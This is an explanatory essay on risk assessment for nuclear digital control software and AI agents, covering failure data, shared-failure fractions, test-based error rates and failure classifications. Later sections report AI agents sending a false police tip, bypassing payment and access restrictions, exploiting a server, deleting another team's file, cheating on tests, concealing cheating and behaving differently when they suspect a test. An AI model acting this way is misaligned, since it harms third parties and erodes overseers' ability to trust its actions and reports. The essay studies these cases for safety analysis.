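The causes are clearest in the reports to the regulator. Of the 20 software-related events, nine came from design and modelling errors, five from incorrect logic, five from wrong settings and one from an inadequate procedure. In IRIS, 109 of the 178 software-related events have no known cause. Programming errors account for 16, which is 9% of the total but 23% of the events with a recorded cause. If programming errors also caused all the unexplained events, they would account for 70% of the total.

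The digital share of all reports to the regulator rose from 1.37% in 2016 to 5.56% in 2023, largely because the total number of reports fell from 364 to 144. The number of digital events only rose from five to eight. Plants may also have had more digital equipment by 2023, but the study has no figures for how much.

The records lack the denominator needed to calculate a failure probability. IRIS contains demands and running hours for pumps, valves and generators but not for software, which it does not identify as a separate device. Twenty failures would mean a probability of 0.002 if the software had faced 10,000 demands, and 0.00002 if it had faced a million. An analyst could use the demand counts for pumps and valves connected to failed software, but this would leave out software that never failed and so tend to overstate the failure rate. The researchers write at one point that the trends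 provide "updated failure probabilities", but they derive none from either database.

*Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026), a companion conference paper, concludes more explicitly that the data can help analysts choose which failures to model but cannot yet support routine estimates of reliability. It also notes that deciding which events counted as digital took judgement, and it reports no measure of agreement between reviewers. Frequent failures are not necessarily important to safety. Radiation monitors and plant process computers account for 338 of the 636 IRIS events, and PRAs generally do not model either.

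Spurious shutdowns are one kind of failure whose frequency can be estimated, because the reactors' operating time is known. Digital failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor shutdowns from 2016 to 2023. The United States had roughly 95 operating reactors in those years, so there was about one such shutdown per 40 reactor-years. An event tree needs this sort of frequency for a spurious shutdown, although this figure combines hardware and software failures. It doesn't help estimate how often a protection system would fail to act in an emergency.

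Aviation has a similar figure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that found 67 computer-related incidents in about 336 million hours of commercial service, or two per ten million hours. Because reporting was voluntary, the true rate is probably higher.

### Six models of one protection system

Data this thin could lead different analysts to very different results. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Digital I&C PSA* (2024) describes a comparison in which six organisations modelled the same invented plant. (I&C stands for instrumentation and control, and PSA, or probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA.) The plant's protection system has four divisions, each with two subsystems, and acts when two of the four divisions signal that action is needed. The modelled accident begins when the reactor loses its main water supply.

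All six models used the same invented failure data. The software failure probabilities were 0.0001 per demand for each application program and 0.00001 for the operating software of each type of module. For each model, the table shows the predicted frequency of damage to the reactor core, how often the signal to shut down the reactor fails, and how much of the total loss of the protection system comes from software.

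| Organisation | Basic events in the model | Core damage per year | Shutdown signal fails, per demand | Share of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF, France | 64 | 0.0000633 | 0.000250 | 66–70% |
| VTT, Finland | 72 | 0.0000632 | 0.000237 | 66–70% |
| GRS, Germany | 460 | 0.0000668 | 0.000321 | Under 4% |
| KAERI, South Korea | 2,664 | 0.0000628 | 0.000238 | 66–70% |
| NRG, Netherlands | 5,546 | 0.0000778 | 0.000540 | 29% |
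| ÚJV, Czech Republic | 5,857 | 0.0000730 | 0.000450 | 15% |

The highest figure for core damage is only 1.24 times the lowest. This ratio understates how much the models differ, because all six treat the pumps and valves identically, which adds 0.0000508 per year to each figure. Without that shared amount, the highest figure is 2.25 times the lowest, close to the spread in the figures for the shutdown signal.

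EDF's 64 events and KAERI's 2,664 gave almost the same results, so the extra detail made little difference. Results differed because of a few decisions about shared failures. NRG and ÚJV had to model 16 identical input modules, which can fail together in tens of thousands of combinations. Their modelling tool merged every combination of four or more into one event with a probability of 0.00033, more than ten times what EDF, VTT and KAERI calculated by other means. GRS combined hardware and software before deciding how much of their failure probability the channels shared, so it applied a shared fraction of about 4% to software, while most of the others assumed that identical programs always fail together. After the group corrected for such choices, all six results agreed to within 1%.

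This agreement came after the participants adopted a common definition of which components could fail together, according to *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023). In the first comparison, participants had decided this for themselves, and the results showed "extreme variability". They had also adjusted the invented data so that mechanical and digital failures would both matter, so the share of software in the table does not indicate its share in a real plant.

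When the modellers assumed instead that the two subsystems had nothing in common, the probability that the shutdown signal fails dropped by a factor of about a thousand, to between 0.00000012 and 0.00000034. The probability that the signal to release pressure from the reactor fails hardly dropped, because only one subsystem can generate it.

The group also varied the software failure probabilities. At 0.001 or more, software dominated the results of most models, while lowering the probabilities below their original values changed the results little. For a plant like this one, evidence that software fails less than once in 10,000 demands would therefore be very useful, but evidence that it fails less than once in a million would be hardly more useful. The exercise did not establish which value is right. Porthin and colleagues write that there is still no consensus on how to estimate software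 failure probabilities, and that analysts typically use standard values or expert judgement.

### How much do two channels share?

If two channels each fail on one demand in 1,000, and they fail independently, both fail on the same demand with probability 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. But if 10% of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both, a share analysts call the *beta factor*, those causes contribute 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The remaining failures contribute 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00000081. The total is about 0.0001, nearly all of it from shared causes, which is about a hundred times the independent figure.

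Halving the failures that affect only one channel would barely change the result, while halving the shared fraction would cut it almost in half. An analyst with time to investigate only one of these numbers should choose the shared fraction.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collected published values for it from a Norwegian handbook for the offshore industry, the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), Idaho National Laboratory and Nordic nuclear analysts.

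| Origin | Equipment | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore handbook | Hardwired safety systems | 3% |
| Offshore handbook | Programmable safety systems | 5% |
| EPRI | Digital components in plants that follow its engineering framework | 5% |
| Idaho | Two types of processor in a reactor shutdown system | 17% and 21% |
| Nordic analysts | Redundant copies of the same software | 100% |

An analyst who applied this table's 5% to two copies of one program could underestimate their probability of joint failure by a factor of 20. The lower values mostly describe hardware, and the offshore handbook relied heavily on manufacturers' estimates and expert judgement for this type of equipment.

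The regulator's report also distinguishes two problems that engineers call common-cause failure. In the first, redundant digital channels fail together. A shared fraction suits this case. In the second, a single failure in a digital system disables several pumps or valves that the system controls. The analyst can show this dependence in the fault tree by putting the same software event under each affected pump or valve.

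### Idaho's method

Idaho National Laboratory has developed a method for both identifying failure modes and estimating the probabilities of shared failures. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Shorthill and colleagues, 2022) starts with a fault tree for the hardware and adds software failures to it. For programs that control equipment, these failures are the four kinds of unsafe command from STPA. For programs that only pass on information, the framework defines corresponding failures, such as an alarm that stays silent or a temperature reading that is too low.

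They then look for common causes at each level of redundancy. One reactor shutdown system has 16 identical logic processors in four divisions, each with two racks of two processors. The tree includes the failure of all 16, of the four in one division, and of the two in one rack.

In a second case, the team analysed a display that tells operators whether the reactor core has enough cooling. The display has two identical divisions. The team found 13 minimal cut sets for software, and each was a single common-cause failure of both divisions, so the second division offers no protection against any of them. For example, the same fault could make both divisions report a core temperature below the real one, so that the operator sees no reason to shut the reactor down.

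There are two procedures for estimating the probabilities. One, BAHAMAS, is for software with little test data. It assumes that every fault began as a human error during development. The analyst lists the development tasks, assigns each a probability of error, rates the reviews that might have caught the error, and combines these inputs in a Bayesian network. In an earlier Idaho case study, this gave a failure probability of 0.000187 for a reactor shutdown system. Testing could check such a figure, since about 16,000 demands without a failure would support it.

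ORCAS is for software with plenty of test data. It sorts the defects found in testing into classes and estimates how many remain from the rate at which testers are still finding them. It then uses a table built from past defect reports to convert defect classes into failure modes. In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language-processing model to build that table faster. The two people who labelled reports by hand agreed well overall, but for some reports they could not decide which of two failure modes fitted better, which makes the resulting probabilities less certain.

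The last step is to estimate the shared fraction. The analyst grades a group of similar components from A (weak defence) to E (strong defence) on seven factors, including testing, the similarity of their inputs and the developers' safety culture. Each grade carries a fixed number of points, and the shared fraction is the sum of the points divided by 100,000. The table applies these points to two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands.

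| Grade on all seven factors | Shared fraction | Both channels fail |
|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 0.00076 |
| B | 13.5% | 0.00014 |
| C | 2.4% | 0.000025 |
| D | 0.43% | 0.0000053 |
| E | 0.076% | 0.0000018 |

Choosing between B and C is a matter of judgement, and the choice changes the answer by more than a factor of five. Even the worst grades leave a quarter of the failures independent. That can be true of channels that receive different inputs, but not of two copies of one program with the same input and stored data.

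Shorthill and colleagues also count the groups that an analyst has to grade. Components can share inputs, required functions or designs. With one common input, two functions and two designs, there are 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 possible groups, because components can share either or both of the functions and either or both of the designs. With three functions and three designs, there are 1 × 7 × 7 = 49. Separate designs do not rule out shared failures. In 1990, four mathematics programs from different companies, written in different programming languages, all produced the same incorrect results.

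Bao and colleagues describe their case studies as demonstrations based on very limited design information and test data. The method gives analysts an orderly way to estimate a failure probability and lets others see the judgements behind it. Nobody has yet compared its estimates with the failures of a real protection system over many demands.

### Error rates on test data

For a learned component, the usual evidence is the error rate on labelled examples that engineers kept out of training. If the sign reader misreads 20 of 10,000 test pictures, the estimate of p is 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12% to 0.31%. Failure rates are easier to estimate for learned components than for protection software, because many learned components fail often enough for engineers to measure the rate with an ordinary test.

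Engineers can't reliably estimate a version's failure probability from the same test set they used to choose it. Suppose they train 20 networks, each with a true failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and test all of them on 30,000 pictures. Each network has a 5% chance of a perfect score. If their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one gets a perfect score. Engineers who report only that network and apply the 3/n rule would greatly overstate the evidence that it is reliable. They can avoid this by choosing the version first and then testing it on fresh pictures.

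Machine-learning theory offers another kind of evidence, the *generalisation bound*. This is a theorem that limits how far the error rate on new data can exceed the error rate on data already seen. A simple one applies to a test set of n examples. With at least 95% confidence,

p ≤ test error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n).

For 10,000 examples, the added margin is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. Shrinking it to 0.0001 would take 150 million examples. The 3/n rule needs only 30,000 for the same limit because it applies only when the test finds no errors, while this bound holds for any error rate.

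Other bounds use the training data themselves, which saves collecting a test set. They have to allow for the fact that training selected the network because it fitted those data. If training could have produced any of N different networks, and the chosen one makes no errors on n training examples, then with 95% confidence

p ≤ (ln N + ln 20) / n.

Suppose a small network has a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits. N is then 2 to the power of 32 million, and ln N is about 22 million. With 50,000 training pictures, the formula limits p to 440, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. The engineers would need more than 220 billion pictures to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000. Theorists have found much tighter bounds for some networks by counting only the parameter settings that training is likely to choose. For the small probabilities that a risk analysis needs, a few tens of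 thousands of fresh test pictures are still far more informative.

Both formulas assume that the examples are independent and that future inputs will follow the same distribution. For a car or a power plant, the second assumption is harder to defend than the first.

### When the environment changes

Suppose the sign reader misreads 0.1% of signs in clear weather and 2% in fog. If fog makes up 5% of its use, the failure probability is

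0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%.

In a region where fog makes up 20% of use, it is

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 2% = 0.48%.

That is almost two and a half times as high, even though the network is the same. A manufacturer that tested the network only in the first region could correctly report 0.195% and still mislead buyers in the second.

The separate rates are therefore more useful than the average. An analyst can make the weather a branch in the event tree, with a failure probability of 0.001 without fog and 0.02 with fog, and change only the share of fog for each region. But each rate needs enough data of its own. A test of 10,000 pictures in the first region contains about 500 with fog, and at 2% the network misreads about ten of them. Ten errors in 500 are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.4%, and at that rate the total for the foggier region would be 0.76% instead of 0.48%. If the test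 contained no fog, the analyst would know only that the total for the first region lies between 0.095% and 5.095%.

Weather is at least a condition people can name in advance. Idaho's researchers have tried a more general approach, judging each prediction by how well the training data cover the current input. DARE, a method in the 2024 study by Shorthill and colleagues, runs beside a control system with a learned component. It uses *kernels*, functions that give training examples near the current input more weight than distant ones. With a typical kernel, e^(−d/L), where d is the distance from the current input and L is set to 0.2, a training example has a weight of 0.61 at a distance of 0.1 but only 0.007 at a distance of 1. If every training example is far away, the prediction has little support.

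The case study uses a control system for EBR-II, an experimental reactor in Idaho. A learned model predicts the temperature at the centre of the fuel during an accident in which the two coolant pumps slow down and then recover. The researchers applied DARE to three sets of test data and, for one of them, compared the predictions with the model's success rate from moment to moment. They also let a temperature sensor drift while the reactor ran steadily, so the model received false readings.

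A score for how close an input is to the training data is nearer to what an operator needs than an average error rate, because it applies to the current prediction. But the score is not a failure probability, since a picture of an "end of 80" sign may lie very close to hundreds of training pictures that all carry the wrong label. To turn the score into a probability, engineers have to check how often predictions with that score are wrong, and the result depends on the conditions in which they check.

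### Errors that repeat

Pai's monitor for "No Entry" signs fails only if the network misses a sign in at least 7 of the 12 images. If the network missed the sign in 10% of images and the misses were independent, the monitor would fail on about one sign in 20,000.

However, successive images of one sign are nearly identical. Suppose 1% of signs, perhaps because they are dirty, are missed in every image, and the network misses each of the others in about 9% of images. The average is still 10% per image, but the monitor now fails on all of those always-missed signs, or about one sign in 100, which is 200 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. An error rate per image cannot distinguish the two cases, so an analyst needs the error rate per sign, which means testing on whole approaches to a sign.

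Repetition also reduces the value of test data. If 30,000 test images come from 300 approaches with 100 images each, and the images within an approach succeed or fail together, the images amount to only 300 independent tests. A perfect score then supports an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the failure probability, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent tests would support.

The same problem affects backup components. Two copies of one network that receive the same picture have a shared fraction of 100%. Giving each copy its own camera helps less than it seems to. Take the error rates for clear weather and fog, with fog in 5% of use, and suppose that the two copies err independently once the weather is known. Both are wrong with probability

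0.95 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.02² = 0.000021.

Multiplying the average rate by itself gives 0.00195² = 0.0000038, which is too low by a factor of five and a half, even though the two cameras in this example share only the weather. In practice two copies also share everything learned in training, so their joint error rate will usually be higher still.

Engineers can measure this dependence by giving both components the same 10,000 test situations and counting the joint errors. If each component is wrong 20 times and their errors are independent, the expected number of joint errors is 0.04, so even two or three would be strong evidence of a shared cause. If there were eight, the components would share about 40% of their errors. Protection software fails too rarely for its dependence to be measured this way. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 demands and share 10% of their failures, they would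 fail together only about once in 100,000 demands on average.

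## Does the classification work for general-purpose models and agents?

The sign reader does one task and has ten possible answers, so engineers can list its wrong answers and count how often each occurs. A *language model*, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, writes text in reply to whatever someone types. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, which it uses over many steps to complete a task. The same model can summarize a contract and repair a program, and it has no fixed list of functions or range of outputs. Some of its failures also develop over many steps, each of which looks normal on its own.

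### Functions that depend on the request

In Thieme and colleagues' method, the analyst begins with a datasheet that states a function's purpose, inputs and outputs. But a language model's purpose depends on the request. The model builds its reply from short pieces of text. With 50,000 possible pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different replies of 100 pieces, so nobody can list all the wrong ones. Many requests also have more than one right answer.

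Repeating a request can also produce a different reply, because most services choose each piece partly at random. In the formula for failure probability per demand, f(x) can then no longer be just 0 or 1, and q(x), the share of runs on input x that fail, takes its place:

p = Σ P(x) × q(x)

One successful run no longer shows that the model handles an input correctly. If the model fails on 10% of runs, it still has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing five in a row.

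Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, similarly distinguishes narrow learned components from language models in nuclear plants. Engineers can treat a narrow learned component much like deterministic software, since they can check to some extent that the same input gives the same output. Language models can make things up, so Bye thinks nobody can trust them completely. A model that is right 94% of the time may be good enough elsewhere, but nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

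One remedy is to restrict what the model is used for. Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, argues that the risks of general models are intractable to evaluate until someone defines the models' operating conditions. Aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs against specific requirements and don't certify a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore proposes assessing risk separately for each intended use, based on an *operational design domain*, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is designed to work.

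Such a restriction makes the functional failure modes usable again. Bye suggests that language models might filter alarms in a control room, in addition to the operators' analysis. An analyst can write a datasheet for that job and define the filter's possible failures, such as hiding an important alarm, showing a false one or responding too late. But this works only while the model is confined to that job, and developers give agents tools so that they can do more.

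### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which an agent did something it should not have done on a real website. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip through the page's form.

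Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the site contained no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

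At least three entries in the 2020 classification could describe this event.

| Failure mode | Why it fits | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Additional functionality | Nobody asked the model to contact the police | The task was to invent tasks and carry them out |
| Output at the wrong time (spurious) | The police received a tip that no witness had sent | The entry leaves out what the tip contained |
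| Incorrect value | The tip was false | The task had no correct value to compare it with |

"Spurious output" is the most useful of these for a fault tree or event tree because it describes what reached the external interface. From there, the analyst can add branches for whether the spam filter catches the tip and, if it doesn't, whether detectives recognize the tip as worthless or spend time on it. These branches would be the same if a prankster or a faulty script had sent the tip.

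The description omits the invented evidence, which made the tip potentially harmful, and the gap in the instructions, which the developers could have fixed. It also leaves out how long the failure stayed hidden. Bot Mutiny cites a report that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the tip. The analyst also has trouble choosing how general to make the event. There may never be enough cases of "false tip to a homicide unit" to estimate its frequency, while "spurious output" could mean anything from a duplicate search to a false accusation.

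The analyst can do better by dividing the episode into steps. The model chose an action on the page, wrote the text, filled in the form and submitted it. Submitting it was the critical step, because the text would have done no harm as an unsent draft, and the model did this through a tool. A model can write almost anything, but a browser accepts only a few kinds of command, such as opening a page, typing and clicking. An analyst can list those commands and ask when each would be unsafe, much as in STPA. The answer still depends on the page, because an agent uses the same click to send a tip to the police as to search a library catalogue.

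### Right answers by forbidden routes

The police tip was a bad output, but in other cases from the same report, the agent may have delivered what the user wanted. In one, a researcher at Anthropic was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project. A state agency charged a fee for access to its database, but the model found a token in the agency's public dashboard and used it to query the database without paying. An analyst who looked only at the output would record a success if the data were correct and arrived on time.

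In another case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's server. It found a script there that returned any file on request, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and exploited it to run commands on the server. Each request may have been well formed. The failure was the whole course of action, and an analyst who checked each message separately for missing, late or wrong values would miss it.

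Such behaviour fits the 2020 list's entry "additional functionality", because nobody specified that the agent should break into a server. But the entry would also cover Anthropic's fourth category, in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages. This makes the entry as uninformative as "incorrect value" was for the sign reader. Analysts could divide it by the type of limit the agent crossed, such as a limit on access, payment or contact with outsiders.

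Anthropic's four categories come close to this. They describe what the agent did: it exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction on data, or got around a limit in its own tool. In risk analysis, these are failure modes of the whole agent. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. Persistence is closer to a cause, but it does not explain the police tip, where Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and did not intend to mislead anyone. The two causes call for different changes in training, even if both lead to an unwanted request to a website.

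### Classifications made for agents

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses, published a *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. The taxonomy draws on the team's tests of agents and on discussions with other specialists. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures new to agents from those already known in other AI systems. A demonstration with an email assistant shows that one of the attacks works, but not how often such failures occur or whether the taxonomy is complete.

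Like Microsoft's 2019 catalogue, this one mixes causes, modes and effects. "Memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants instructions in the notes that an agent keeps between tasks, is a cause. "Hallucination" is a mode. "Organizational knowledge loss", in which people forget how to do work they have handed to agents, is an effect. The mixture suits a security team looking for things to test, but not an analyst who wants to add up probabilities.

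*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, also from 2025, has stronger evidence behind it. The team studied systems in which several language-model agents divide a task among themselves. Expert annotators read about 150 records of such work and grouped the problems into 14 failure modes, covering system design, coordination between agents, and checking of the result. The team also tested whether different annotators applied the labels in the same way. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Thieme and colleagues reported no such test of their list.

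Several of the 14 resemble functional failure modes. The matches below are a reading of the definitions and not part of either study.

| Failure in a multi-agent system | Closest functional failure mode |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks the result, or only part of it | No validation |
| The check passes a wrong result | Incorrect value accepted |
| An agent ignores what another has told it | Omission |
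| The agents stop before the work is done | Omission |
| The agents drift away from the task | Incorrect functionality |

The first two match well because the designers of these systems often give each agent a role, such as planner, programmer or tester. A tester has a function that an analyst can describe, even if a language model performs it. "Drift away from the task" matches badly because it develops over a whole conversation. Other entries are causes, such as the loss of earlier parts of the conversation. The study is also about why agents fail to finish their work, so it is less useful for agents that finish the work but harm somebody else along the way.

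Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog uses "failure modes" for still larger units. Its case studies include agents that alter records, hide a change to code, mislabel a transcript, or coach a human proxy. They are meant to turn abstract worries into behaviour that others can measure. The blog's definition of agentic misalignment includes the model's pursuit of its own motivation against the user's instructions. A risk analyst would list the motivation as a cause and only the altered record as the failure mode, since an ordinary bug can alter records too.

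In *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, the risk analyst Valiaveedu (2026) names five areas in which an AI system in a safety-critical plant can fail: prediction, detection, monitoring, system health and human factors. Prediction, for example, has two fault modes, over-prediction and under-prediction. Both are true failure modes and suit a network that estimates a temperature, but neither describes an agent that invents a witness. Valiaveedu derives the five areas from a command-and-control view of such systems, not from records of failures.

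*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct proposal to use PRA itself. Assessors start from aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and its *affordances* (what its surroundings allow it to do), rather than from its functions. They trace pathways from these aspects to harm in society, place each pathway in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. The method sorts sources of hazard and chains of effects more than failure modes. The bands depend heavily on the assessors' judgement, though the written record lets other people challenge it.

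In the case of the police tip, someone doing such an analysis could have started from the agent's ability to submit forms on live websites and identified "false reports to public authorities" as a risk before any failure happened. The analysis would not have shown which check in the software should have stopped the submission. A list of functional failure modes is better for identifying that check, provided someone has designed one.

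### Can a list of component failures find a system's hazards?

Khlaaf objects to using FMEA for AI systems at all, for two reasons. First, FMEA looks for defects in components, but some hazards arise from interactions between components, or from a system that does exactly what its makers intended. Second, Khlaaf argues that because software failures are systematic, measuring software's safety through random failures, as engineers do for hardware, is technically infeasible and would not uncover the design problems behind the failures.

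Events since 2023 support the first point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during security tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the internet. The tests presumably called for breaking into simulated computers, so an analyst who reviewed the model's outputs one by one could have judged every command correct. The hazard came from the combination of the model, its instructions and the open connection.

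Khlaaf still gives FMEA a place within a more general framework that covers the behaviour of the whole system, and recommends building on MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety. That leaves room for functional failure modes. The 2020 method also requires analysts to define the context and follow each failure to an external interface, so it is broader than a list of broken parts. However, it still starts from failures and can miss accidents in which nothing fails.

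A combined analysis of a web agent might look like this:

1. The loss to avoid is that a false report misleads the police.
2. The unsafe action is to submit a form when a person at the other end would take it for a genuine report.
3. The safety requirement is that a gateway, written as ordinary code, blocks such forms unless a person approves them.
4. The functional failure modes then apply to the gateway. It may not run (omission), run without checking the form (no validation), pass a form it should block (incorrect value accepted) or block a harmless one (correct value rejected).

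The system-level steps find the hazard, and the functional list helps find weaknesses in the safeguard. The list works here because the gateway, unlike the agent, has a written requirement. Anthropic has built something similar, and Bot Mutiny reports that the new tooling blocked all of the described cases in Anthropic's tests. That is a reasonable first check, but the developers already knew about those cases, and the next agent may find a route that nobody has seen.

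Bye and Valiaveedu both prefer to rely on conventional systems for safety. Bye suggests that people may be able to use unsafe AI safely if the system is confined and the safety claim rests on traditional equipment. Valiaveedu calls such equipment "Guardian Angels", deterministic systems that take over when the risk rises. Valiaveedu also argues that analysts should stop treating AI failures as independent of other failures, which is particularly relevant to agents. If an agent tries something forbidden in 0.8% of its runs and a gateway misses one forbidden action in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives eight failures per million runs. But the true figure could be much higher, because a persistent agent may respond to a blocked request by looking for another way past the gateway.

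Khlaaf's second objection is weaker as a general claim. Risk analysts need only the inputs to vary, not the software to fail at random, and the experts at Brookhaven's workshop accepted failure probabilities for software on related grounds. But the objection does identify a difficulty with learned systems. Khlaaf points out that the design of a learned model determines "how it learns, but not what it will learn", so strict development methods support a claim of reliability much less than they do for conventional software. Such a claim therefore has to rely more on measurement, and the paper leaves estimating likelihoods to later research.

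### Rates from tests and from records

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, provides such measurements. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios run in 11 simulated environments and that the testers repeat each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

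Across 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A difference this large is useful to a company choosing between agents. It also means an analyst can't look up a single cheating rate for all agents, as they might look up a failure rate for a type of pump.

The published rate is the mean over the 25 scenarios, weighted equally. A mean of 0.8% can come from an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or from one that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If a fifth of a company's jobs resemble that one scenario, the second agent would cheat in 0.2 × 20% = 4% of the company's jobs, five times the published rate. If none do, it would not cheat at all. An analyst therefore needs the rate for each scenario and the company's own mix of jobs. Valiaveedu proposes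 something similar for narrow networks, with a separate failure probability for each range of an input such as temperature. Temperature is easy to divide into ranges, but there is no agreed way to divide up the tasks people might give an agent.

A cheating rate also combines events with very different consequences. An agent that tampers with its own score may waste an afternoon, while one that deletes another team's file can stop that team's work. Testers would have to report these events separately for an event tree, so each rate would be based on fewer cases.

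*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated. This is compatible with a rate of 0.8%, since a model counts as having cheated after doing so once. Most of the models also did not admit to cheating when asked, so an operator cannot rely on an agent's own account to discover a failure.

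Counts of agents acting against real organizations show most clearly how much a rate depends on what is counted in its denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs. The testers had given it a hacking challenge, deliberately connected it to the internet and switched off the safeguards that general-release models have. The other rows come from the searches Anthropic made after the four incidents in its own tests.

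| Setting | Cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking challenge | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| Security tests that Anthropic believed could have had internet access | 3 | 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts with possible signs of internet access | 4 | 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 4 | 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The first rate is about 25 million times the last. Most of the difference probably comes from opportunity, because an agent without internet access cannot break into a real computer however it behaves. The rows also involve different models and different thresholds for what counts as a case. The larger counts depend on how reliable the search was. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and its wider search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts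 that a first scan had flagged.

A risk model can use the top row as a conditional probability of about 21% (95% confidence interval roughly 10% to 36%), given this challenge, an open connection and no safeguards. The probability that those conditions occur together belongs elsewhere in the tree. The bottom row is of little use for any particular deployment because it is an average over 481 million mixed transcripts.

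### When a model suspects a test

All these rates apply in use only if the model behaves as it does in the test. With a pump, the main danger is that engineers test it under the wrong conditions. A language model can also behave differently because it detects from the wording of a task that it may be in a test.

The model that sent the police tip, Claude Haiku 4.5, provides an example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes a group of safety tests that used extreme scenarios to see whether a model would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. In all three kinds of scenario, Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explains that it withheld the full results because it did not trust them to represent what the model would do in a real situation of that kind.

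The size of the error depends on two unknown rates. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, r₁ its failure rate when it does and r₂ its failure rate when it does not. The test then measures

a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂.

Suppose a model classifies 80% of its test runs as likely tests, and fails in 1% of those runs and 10% of the others. Its measured failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If it never classifies real use as a likely test, its failure rate there is 10%. Running the test a million times would make the 2.8% estimate more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate in real use.

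Anthropic expected that Haiku 4.5 also recognized the scenarios as tests in runs where its written reasoning did not mention it, so excluding only the runs that mention it would leave some suspicious runs in the sample. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. This prevents models from learning the answers in advance, but it does not make a test look like real work.

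Tests can also overstate a model's failure rate, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if it thought real people were affected. An analyst who does not know the direction of the error for a particular model cannot correct the measured rate, or even call it an upper or lower limit. Records of real use would avoid this problem, but someone first has to notice the failures in them, and in Philadelphia neither Anthropic nor the police noticed for more than two months.
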